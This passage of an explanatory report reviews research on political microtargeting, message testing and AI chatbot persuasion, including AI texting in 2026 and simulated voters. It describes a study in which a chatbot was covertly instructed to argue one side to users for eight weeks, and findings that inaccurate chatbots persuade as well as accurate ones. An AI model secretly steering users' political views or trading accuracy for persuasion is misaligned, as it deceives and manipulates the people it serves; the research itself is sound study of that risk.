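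The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica's models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were likely to be much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's own staff doubted the results. The firm advertised thousands of pieces of information on every American adult, a claim the ICO thought was probably exaggerated. Denham described the methods as "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology", according to the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). Kogan, who had reason to play down his part, told MPs that his personality scores were too inaccurate to be much use for targeting individuals.

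Better evidence that personality targeting can work comes from advertising. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues ran three experiments on Facebook that reached about 3.5 million people (*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, 2017). They chose audiences by "likes" associated with a particular personality trait. In one experiment, they showed advertisements for a beauty retailer to likely extraverts and likely introverts. The extravert version had a woman dancing in a crowd, and the introvert version was quieter. People who saw the version that matched their supposed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something. Matching also increased clicks and downloads in the other two experiments, which advertised a crossword app and a simple game.

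Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in 2018 that these were not true randomised experiments. Within each audience, Facebook's software selects who sees an advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The people who saw the matching version may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one in ways unrelated to the match. Other critics pointed to the low response rate. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Raising such a low rate by half may be profitable for a retailer, but it would move few votes, and it is presumably harder to change which party people support than which make-up they buy.

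Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica moved votes. That would require comparing people who got its messages with similar people who did not, and neither the firm nor its critics have published such a comparison. Its record with clients proves little either way. Ted Cruz used its personality profiles in the 2016 Republican primaries and lost the nomination to Trump. Trump's campaign then hired the firm and won, but his digital director, Brad Parscale, said in a 2017 television interview that the campaign had not used the profiles because he didn't think they worked. Former campaign staff said they had relied mainly on the Republican National Committee's voter file, which the party had developed to catch up with Obama.

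### Audience and wording, or platform?

Obama's analysts mostly took his positions as given and tested messages about them. He had signed the health-care law in 2010, and their experiments helped decide which part of it to mention to which women. The letters on women's issues came closer to a choice of emphasis, because the test results led the campaign to build a whole series around the subject and send it to conservatives. Clinton's campaign used Ada to help decide where she should go and where she should advertise. Cambridge Analytica sold Cruz a way to choose audiences and wording, but he chose his own policies.

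Older methods may have had more influence on policy than newer ones. Nickerson and Rogers recall that before campaigns had scores for individual voters, a "numbers-driven campaign" was one in which candidates watched the polls and adjusted their policies to suit. Bill Clinton's adviser Dick Morris even commissioned a poll to choose where the president should go on holiday. One reason for the change is that the newer methods depend on experiments, which work much better for letters than for policy positions. A campaign can test two letters by sending each to half of a street, but it can't openly stand for two immigration policies at once.

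The Republicans' response to their 2012 defeat shows that a party can treat advice on policy very differently from advice on data. Their review noted that Romney had won only 27% of the Hispanic vote, against 44% for Bush in 2004. It described its writers as "not a policy committee", but urged the party to support comprehensive immigration reform and warned that its appeal would otherwise shrink. A year later, WNYC reported, party leaders were promoting their progress on data and steering away from immigration, while a reform bill stalled in the Republican-controlled House. In 2016 Trump won after promising a border wall and mass deportations, close to the opposite of what the review had recommended. Many conservatives had been furious about the advice on immigration and had allies in Congress who could block it, but they had no reason to object to the new voter file and canvassing apps.

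## How many votes targeting and message testing win

Campaigns with good data can use it to choose whom to contact, to match each voter with a message, or to test several messages and send everyone the best one. Obama's analysts did all three at once, so no one can tell from his victories which of them won votes. Researchers have since studied each separately, often with the help of campaigns.

### How much campaigns persuade anyone

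In American general elections, letters and visits from a campaign change almost nobody's mind about how to vote. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports an average persuasive effect of essentially zero across 49 field experiments, in which real campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and researchers compared them with voters who were not contacted. Campaigns did better in primaries and referendums, where voters have no party label to guide them. Some contacts also worked months before a general election, but voters had often forgotten them by election day.

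A few campaigns did much better than this average. Working America, a group linked to the AFL-CIO trade union federation, ran early experiments to find voters it could persuade, then focused on similar people. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls and intuition would have. In another, it won 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in a Senate race. In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice organisation used a survey to find supporters of abortion rights, wrote to tell them that their senator opposed abortion, and changed some of their votes. That opportunity was unusual because many of the senator's own supporters disagreed with him on abortion and the organisation could identify them.

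Advertisements have small effects too. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested presidential advertisements in 59 experiments. They found at best limited evidence that an advertisement's effect depends on its tone, who appears in it or who paid for it, according to *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024).

Some pollsters object that such experiments expose people to too little advertising. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied a much larger amount. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital advertisements against Donald Trump in five battleground states, and withheld them from a randomly chosen control group. It showed people in the other group an average of 754 advertisements each. Turnout in the two groups was almost the same.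 The advertisements raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The researchers had no data on how people voted, so they could not measure whether the advertisements persuaded anyone to switch candidates.

### Matching messages to voters

Microtargeting can improve on a single message only if different voters respond best to different messages. Suppose the Riverside Party has two leaflets about planning reform, and half the electorate rents. The figures are hypothetical persuasive effects in percentage points.

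| Leaflet | Renters | Homeowners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower rents" | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| "Building jobs" | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

Riverside moves opinion by 3.5 points if it sends everyone the better leaflet, and by 4.5 points, or 29% more, if it sends renters "Lower rents" and homeowners the other leaflet. But matching leaflets to groups would gain nothing if homeowners also responded best to "Lower rents", even if that leaflet worked much better on renters.

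Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured this gain in two stages in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. According to *Study*, an MIT News article from the university where several of them worked, they first made video advertisements about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. More than 23,000 people either watched one randomly chosen video or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used a machine-learning program to predict from these people's answers which video would work best on which kind of person. In the second stage, over 5,000 new participants saw the video that had done best overall, a random video, or the one predicted to work best on someone like them. The predictions used between one and four facts about each person.

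Videos matched to a single viewer trait, such as party affiliation, were up to 70% more persuasive than the best single video. Using more traits added nothing. The gain differed a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Even a 70% gain may be small in absolute terms. If the best single video moved opinion by 3 points, matching would move it by about 5. The experiment measured support for policies, and voters are probably slower to change parties.

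There are two likely reasons why extra traits did not help. Once a campaign knows a person's party, their age is useful only if it changes which message works best on them. Each extra trait also divides the test results into smaller groups. If Riverside tested eight leaflets on 24,000 people, 3,000 would see each one. Four yes-or-no traits would split those 3,000 into 16 groups of fewer than 190 on average. The measured effect in a group that small could easily be wrong by five points, which is more than the difference between most leaflets. A good statistical program can reduce this error by pooling information across groups, but can't eliminate it. Parties can't see how each person voted. Companies have an easier time, as David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, because they can see whether a customer bought the product.

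### When AI writes a message for each voter

Tappin and colleagues could choose only among finished videos. A language model can write a new message for each voter, so it might find arguments that no ready-made set contains. So far, experiments have found little or no gain from writing messages for individual voters.

In the best-known test, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts asked people for facts about themselves, such as their age and politics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, used these to write each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Other participants got a message written without personal information, or one tailored to somebody with different traits. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

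| Issue | Tailored | Not tailored | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones (4.83 points against 6.20), though chance could explain the gap. On China and NATO they did clearly worse. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive arguments may appeal to nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 represented particular groups' beliefs crudely and wrote stereotyped messages for them. Better models might avoid such stereotypes, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

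*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4, in experiments with about 3,700 Americans on immigration and schools. Generic messages, tailored messages and most of the short conversations moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, the experiments would probably have detected a 70% gain from tailoring (2.1 points) but could easily have missed a 30% gain (0.9 points).

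These researchers only added a few personal facts to the instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested more thorough methods, including training models on participants' own attitudes and explanations. Personalisation then helped, but much less than training models to be persuasive in general.

Tailoring messages to personality has produced more consistent gains, but these are also small. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked British participants to rate political advertisements that suited people either more or less open to new experiences. Participants found advertisements slightly more persuasive when these matched their own personality. The benefit of a match was less than half as large for advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten as for the originals. The researchers calculate that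 matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, but they count people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the middle of a five-point scale, and someone can find an advertisement convincing and still vote the other way. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that a pop-up warning did not cancel the benefit.

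The latest results are still mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested AI-written donation appeals in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Hackenburg and Margetts similarly found that mistargeted messages were about half as persuasive as untailored ones. Participants in most of these experiments supplied their own traits, but real campaigns often have to guess voters' traits, so a party with poor data could lose votes by tailoring its messages.

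### Large effects on small groups

An average near zero can hide a large effect on a few people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an effect in the 2016 presidential election. About 13,500 Americans installed a program that recorded every ad they saw online during the last six weeks of the campaign. The researchers identified nearly 60,000 voter suppression ads, which discouraged people from voting or misled them about how to vote. Russian operatives had paid for some, including one that urged Black voters to boycott the election. The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted.

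Turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen at least one of these advertisements and 67.8% among otherwise similar people who had seen none, a gap of 1.86 points. The gap was 17.3 points among non-White voters in majority-non-White counties of battleground states, a group the advertisers had disproportionately targeted.

Unlike Acronym's experiment, this study did not assign advertisements at random. Advertisers who want to suppress votes may target people who already seem unlikely to turn out. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past voting, but may have missed others. The overall gap was not statistically significant when they compared people who had seen vote-suppressing advertisements with those who had seen only other political advertisements, or with those who had seen no political advertisements. The estimates for small groups are imprecise. The paper equates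 the average gap with 4.7 million lost votes, but that figure seems to come from applying 1.86% to all of the roughly 250 million American adults, including those who never saw such an advertisement. The study gives good reason to look for effects on subgroups, but its estimate of 17 points is probably far too high.

### Testing one advertisement against another

The evidence for message testing is stronger. Hewitt and colleagues obtained the records of candidate advertisements that American campaigns tested with a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The 146 experiments tested 617 video advertisements, all supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans, on more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service film, such as one about smoking, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes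 every test, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that tested poorly.

| Elections | Average effect of an advertisement (points) | Standard deviation between advertisements (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical advertisement's true effect lies from the average, excluding chance variation in the tests. It is roughly half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average is about 50% more persuasive. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the article's standard deviation for 2018 from 1.5 to 1.4.

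Campaigns can't easily tell in advance which advertisements these will be. Research assistants coded each one for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as whether it was negative, made people angry, gave facts about policy or showed ordinary citizens. Almost none of these features predicted success consistently, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. Stafford suggests in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaign staff judge advertisements by their own reactions, although they are younger and much more political than the voters they need to persuade. An AI adviser that drew general lessons from past campaigns would also struggle to predict which advertisements will work, unless it found patterns that the coded features missed.

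If the standard deviation of advertisements' effects is half the average effect, the best of six advertisements should be about 60% more persuasive than a typical one, provided the tests identify it correctly. Tappin and colleagues found a similar gain, 70%, from matching on one trait. But their matching also depended on testing, because the program needed data from 23,000 people to learn which video suited whom. Most experiments with AI-written messages have found smaller gains or none. A party that can afford either testing or targeting, but not both, should test its messages.

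Four of the article's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells these tests. The academic authors analysed the data independently and had permission to publish whatever they found.

### From survey answers to votes

An advertisement has a much larger persuasive effect in a survey than in an election. Survey participants watch the whole advertisement and give their opinion straight away. At home, viewers may ignore it, see the other side's advertisement next or forget both by election day.

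Hewitt and colleagues estimated the size of this gap for television. Earlier research suggests that a typical Senate campaign spends about $200 on television advertising for each net vote it gains. A net vote is one vote of margin, so a person who switches sides counts as two. If showing an advertisement once to a person who will vote costs about 6 cents, $200 buys around 3,300 showings. Each showing therefore adds about 0.03 percentage points of margin, or 0.015 points of vote share. In surveys from comparable 2020 races, one viewing raised vote share by 1.51 points, with each answer counted as either for or against the candidate. Dividing 1.51 by 0.015 gives a survey-to-field factor of about 100. For presidential advertisements, different estimates of the cost of a vote give factors between roughly 60 and 130.

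This also helps explain how advertising can win votes even though field experiments keep finding no effect. An effect of 0.015 points is far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect, but it can add up when millions of voters each see many advertisements.

The factor of 100 applies to one showing of an American television advertisement. A conversation with a canvasser or chatbot holds people's attention differently, so dividing its survey effect by 100 would be a guess.

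Testing can be useful despite this gap if the advertisements that do best in surveys also do best on television. Hewitt and colleagues assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion on television. They know of no direct test of this assumption, though research on other kinds of messages has found that surveys predict fairly well which ones will change behaviour. The assumption could fail if some advertisements make a strong first impression and others a more lasting one.

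### Who gains from testing

Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns in a typical Senate race to estimate how many votes testing would win. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per respondent to test, and that a campaign pays $200 per net vote without testing. Each simulated campaign split its budget between testing and airtime to win the most votes, which meant spending about 10% to 13% on testing.

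| Total budget | Net votes without testing | Gain from testing | Cost per net vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | $124 |

The larger campaign has five times the money but gains almost ten times as many votes from testing, because it can afford to make more advertisements, test them on more people, and show the best one to a much larger audience. In a state where 5 million people vote, testing would add about 0.03 percentage points to the smaller campaign's margin and 0.3 to the larger one's, so it would change the result only in a very close race. In countries where parties spend far less on advertising, the gain would be smaller and might not justify the cost of the tests.

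AI could make testing affordable for smaller campaigns by cutting the $15,000 cost of making each advertisement. It might also cut the cost of respondents, if simulated voters could predict which advertisement real voters would prefer. But a small campaign would still have little money for airtime, and finding a better advertisement is worth less to a campaign that can't show it to many people.

Democratic campaigns took up testing quickly. Swayable tested advertisements for Democrats in 6 of the 30 most competitive House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 most competitive in 2022. It also did so in every Senate race that analysts rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. Before 2024, when Hewitt and colleagues published their estimate of the value of testing, a campaign could see which of its own advertisements had done best in a survey, but it had much less evidence of how many votes the tests would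 win.

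## How persuasive AI is beside human campaigners and advertisements

A chatbot can answer a voter's objections, which an advertisement can't do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with an AI model moved political opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Campaigns used to need a volunteer or paid canvasser for every conversation with a voter, but software can hold thousands at once. An AI model would therefore be useful to a party even if it were only as persuasive as a canvasser, and in text conversations the best models are now more persuasive.

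### Against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of people in 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that was trying to change their mind, then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted about something non-political.

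AI was more persuasive than every group of people the researchers tested, even though they sought out strong competitors. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also hired the best performers from a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers, and brought in fundraising canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

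| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be chance. (The first four rows pool AI's results across experiments. Within each experiment, AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.)

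In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

AI's lead seems to come from the amount it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants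 could barely tell when a claim was false. A party might therefore find that a chatbot that is careless about accuracy persuades as well as a careful one, at least until journalists report its errors.

The experiment cut length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. It also stopped people from pasting in text, so a campaign volunteer with a file of prepared answers might close part of the gap. Canvassers might also do better on a doorstep than in a chat window.

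### Against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven AI models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a real campaign video. Chatbots raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 points for an advertisement.

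The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left that advertisement blank. The researchers instead estimated the advertisement's effect from one of their earlier experiments, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. In both comparisons, voters also spent more time with the chatbot. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant replied several times. An advertisement may still persuade more people per minute of attention.

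Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that earlier versions of Claude were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. Those chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The improvement since then is consistent with the idea that chatbots persuade more when they write more, although the models and their instructions also changed.

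Other results fit that idea less well. Telling models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive, with no overall gain. Conversations that suggested a concrete action were more persuasive than others, but those with more named sources and statistics were not. Persuasiveness may depend on the number of points a model makes, whether or not it cites evidence for them, but neither research team tested that directly.

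Persuasiveness also depends on the model. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. Those models are now about a year old, and the ranking may have changed. If these differences persist, the companies that build the models will have some influence over campaigns, since they can decide which positions campaigns can use their models to promote.

### From a paid conversation to a vote

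Most of these experiments were about policies, and voters are harder to move on candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American it was "not a huge effect". A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

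The effects of persuasion also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A party that wants these effects to last until polling day has to hold its conversations late in the campaign, when its rivals are also most active.

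In these experiments, participants heard from only one side. In an election, voters may chat with models from rival parties, and much of the models' effect could cancel out.

The AI strategies that change the most opinions are not necessarily the ones that get the most people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So chatbots might help a party get its supporters to vote even if they convert few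 opponents, though signing a petition online takes much less effort than voting.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk to it. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 what it costs to recruit them. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. Running the model added about five cents to each, for a total of $3.68 per conversation. Their survey experiments had found an effect of about 5 points after a month, so they assumed that one conversation in twenty persuades somebody. They also tried offering people $1 to talk, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

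| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

These figures make chatbots look cheaper than they may be. The researchers assumed that an advertisement keeps 1% of its survey effect in the real world and that a conversation keeps all of it. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts they had asked about advertisements. The median answer was 14%, which would cut the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement to about $7. Hewitt and colleagues' estimate of the gap between surveys and elections for television suggests that 1% is closer to the truth, but nobody has measured the equivalent for chatbots. If conversations kept half of their survey effect, persuading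 a voter by chatbot would cost $96 to $148, and chatbots would have little or no advantage. The "persuaded voters" are people who changed their answer about college tuition, and some of them would have voted the same way regardless.

Cheaper AI would barely change these costs, because the model accounts for only five cents of the $3.68. The main obstacle is that few people want to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (just under 1%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers calculate that showing the offer to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them at best.

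### AI texting in the 2026 elections

American campaigns tried to start such conversations by text message in 2026. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and an AI model takes over if the voter replies. According to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a firm called Convos worked with 10 campaigns after its launch in 2025. It wanted to sign up 100 or more campaigns for 2026, and had signed up about half that number by July. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters.

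No published study measures whether AI texting won any votes in the 2026 midterms. The available figures are counts of replies from firms that sell the service and groups that paid for it. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Another firm, Vector Political, told Javaid that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both response rates are close to the 1% in the Facebook and Instagram trial.

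Taylor won easily, but nobody compared voters who got the texts with similar voters who did not. Even if each reply had led to a full conversation, and each conversation had raised her support by 20 points, as the chatbots did for the tuition policy, the texts would have won her about 2,000 votes from 1.1 million people.

Response rates may be hard to raise. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters now ignore campaign texts and that new phone features filter them out of the main inbox. The head of Convos told Javaid that long political texts are over, and the firm's chatbots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Such short openings may get more replies, but if the rest of the exchange is equally brief, AI loses the volume that seems to make it persuasive.

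Voters may also resent being contacted by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them. People found contact from an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human, saw it as more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, and trusted the organisation behind it less. But they were not consistently less willing to take part. In California and North Dakota, campaigns that use a virtual assistant must tell voters so in the first message. This disclosure probably won't make the conversations themselves less persuasive, since Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot had the same effect whether it said it was an AI or a human.

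A campaign could measure how its texts affect turnout by withholding them from a random control group, as Acronym did with its advertisements in 2020. It could also survey both groups afterwards to study vote choice. Outvote, an app that people use to urge their friends to vote, built a random element into its system before the 2018 midterms. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting* estimates that messages from friends raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 1.2.

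### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI companies' chatbots every week for other things, so the companies don't have to find voters who are willing to talk. A company could quietly instruct its chatbot to favour one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that would work. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who spent four weeks using it for everyday tasks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

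Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive scale did detect a small effect. A single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Timing may explain part of this gap, since the researchers asked for people's opinions straight after the open conversation, while a covert argument might have been weeks old by then.

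The researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily, and partway through they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. When the chatbot raised it, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats suggested the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice.

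### Selling the platform a party already has

In Riverside's forecasts, planning reform wins the party 1.6 percentage points less of the vote than a rent freeze would. If the party can't change voters' minds, it can close that gap only by changing its policy. With a persuasive chatbot, it could keep planning reform and try to persuade voters to support it. The chatbot might help an unpopular policy more than a popular one, because there are more opponents to convert. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to a human.

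At current response rates, the effect would be small. If 1% of voters had a conversation and Riverside's support rose by 20 points among them, the party would gain 0.2 points overall. To make up the full 1.6 points, it would have to talk to 8% of the electorate, and people would have to change their vote as readily as their opinion of a policy. If AI becomes that effective, a party with an advantage in persuasion could use it to win support for its existing platform, so it might have less reason to change its positions or to ask a model which ones to take.

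## How well AI predicts what voters will support

If Riverside asks an AI model which housing policy to stand on, the answer will depend on how the model expects voters to react. That improves the party's choice only if the model's forecast is better than the one its staff would have made. Riverside might want to know several things about planning reform, listed here from easiest to hardest:

1. What do voters think of it today?
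2. How would they react to a particular argument for it?
3. Would they still support it after opponents had spent a campaign attacking it?
4. What would they think of it after living with the results for some years?

Researchers have mostly tested AI on predicting current opinion and reactions to messages, because a survey can check those predictions within days. But a party choosing a platform also needs to predict how voters will respond once opponents attack it and, if the party wins, once they see the results.

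### How well campaign professionals do

Campaign professionals are poor at predicting which messages persuade the public, so AI has a low standard to beat, at least on messages. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 messages on 21 issues, such as student debt and border security. Practitioners had used all of these messages, in places like voter guides and politicians' social media posts. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three of the issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions to measure how persuasive each message was. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

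Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. The public overestimated how persuasive the messages were, but once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved their predictions. Stafford, citing an interview with Broockman, notes that they also did not agree with one another. A party that trusts one consultant's instinct is therefore choosing its messages almost at random. This matters because one advertisement is often 50% more persuasive than another.

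The study did not measure how well practitioners forecast voters' reactions to policy positions. They may be better at that, since a politician who has fought several elections has seen voters react to many policies.

### How simulated voters work

Suppose Riverside wants to use simulated voters to estimate support for a rent freeze. Its staff would go through these steps:

1. Draw a sample of, say, 1,000 real people from a survey or voter file, with facts such as their age, education, region and past vote.
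2. Turn each person's facts into a short description, and instruct the AI model to answer as that person would.
3. Add the question and the permitted answers, and record what the model chooses.
4. Weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the electorate, and take the average.

Estimated support = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), where aᵢ is 1 if simulated voter i supports the policy and 0 if not, and wᵢ is that voter's weight. To test a message, staff run the survey once with the message in the instructions and once without it, then subtract the second estimate from the first. Most studies use similarly simple prompts, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025).

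The average can be right even when the answers behind it are wrong. Suppose half the electorate rents and the results are as follows.

| Support for a rent freeze | Renters | Homeowners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Simulated voters | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The simulated average in the last column matches the real one, but Riverside would wrongly conclude from the simulation that almost no homeowners want a rent freeze. The simulated average also becomes inaccurate when the mix of voters changes. If homeowners make up 60% of those who turn out, real support is 48% and simulated support is 42%.

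Simulating more people doesn't fix this. A poll of 1,000 real people usually has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a larger sample reduces it. Adding simulated voters only gives a more precise estimate of the model's output, which may still be far from public opinion.

### Current opinion

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, when they gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and got answers that varied with those backgrounds much as people's do. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues used the method to have ChatGPT rate social and political groups. According to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which summarises both studies, the average ratings could match those of real Americans, but individual ratings varied far too little. Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how ratings depended on traits such as age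 and party. Nearly half of these relationships differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those that differed went in the opposite direction.

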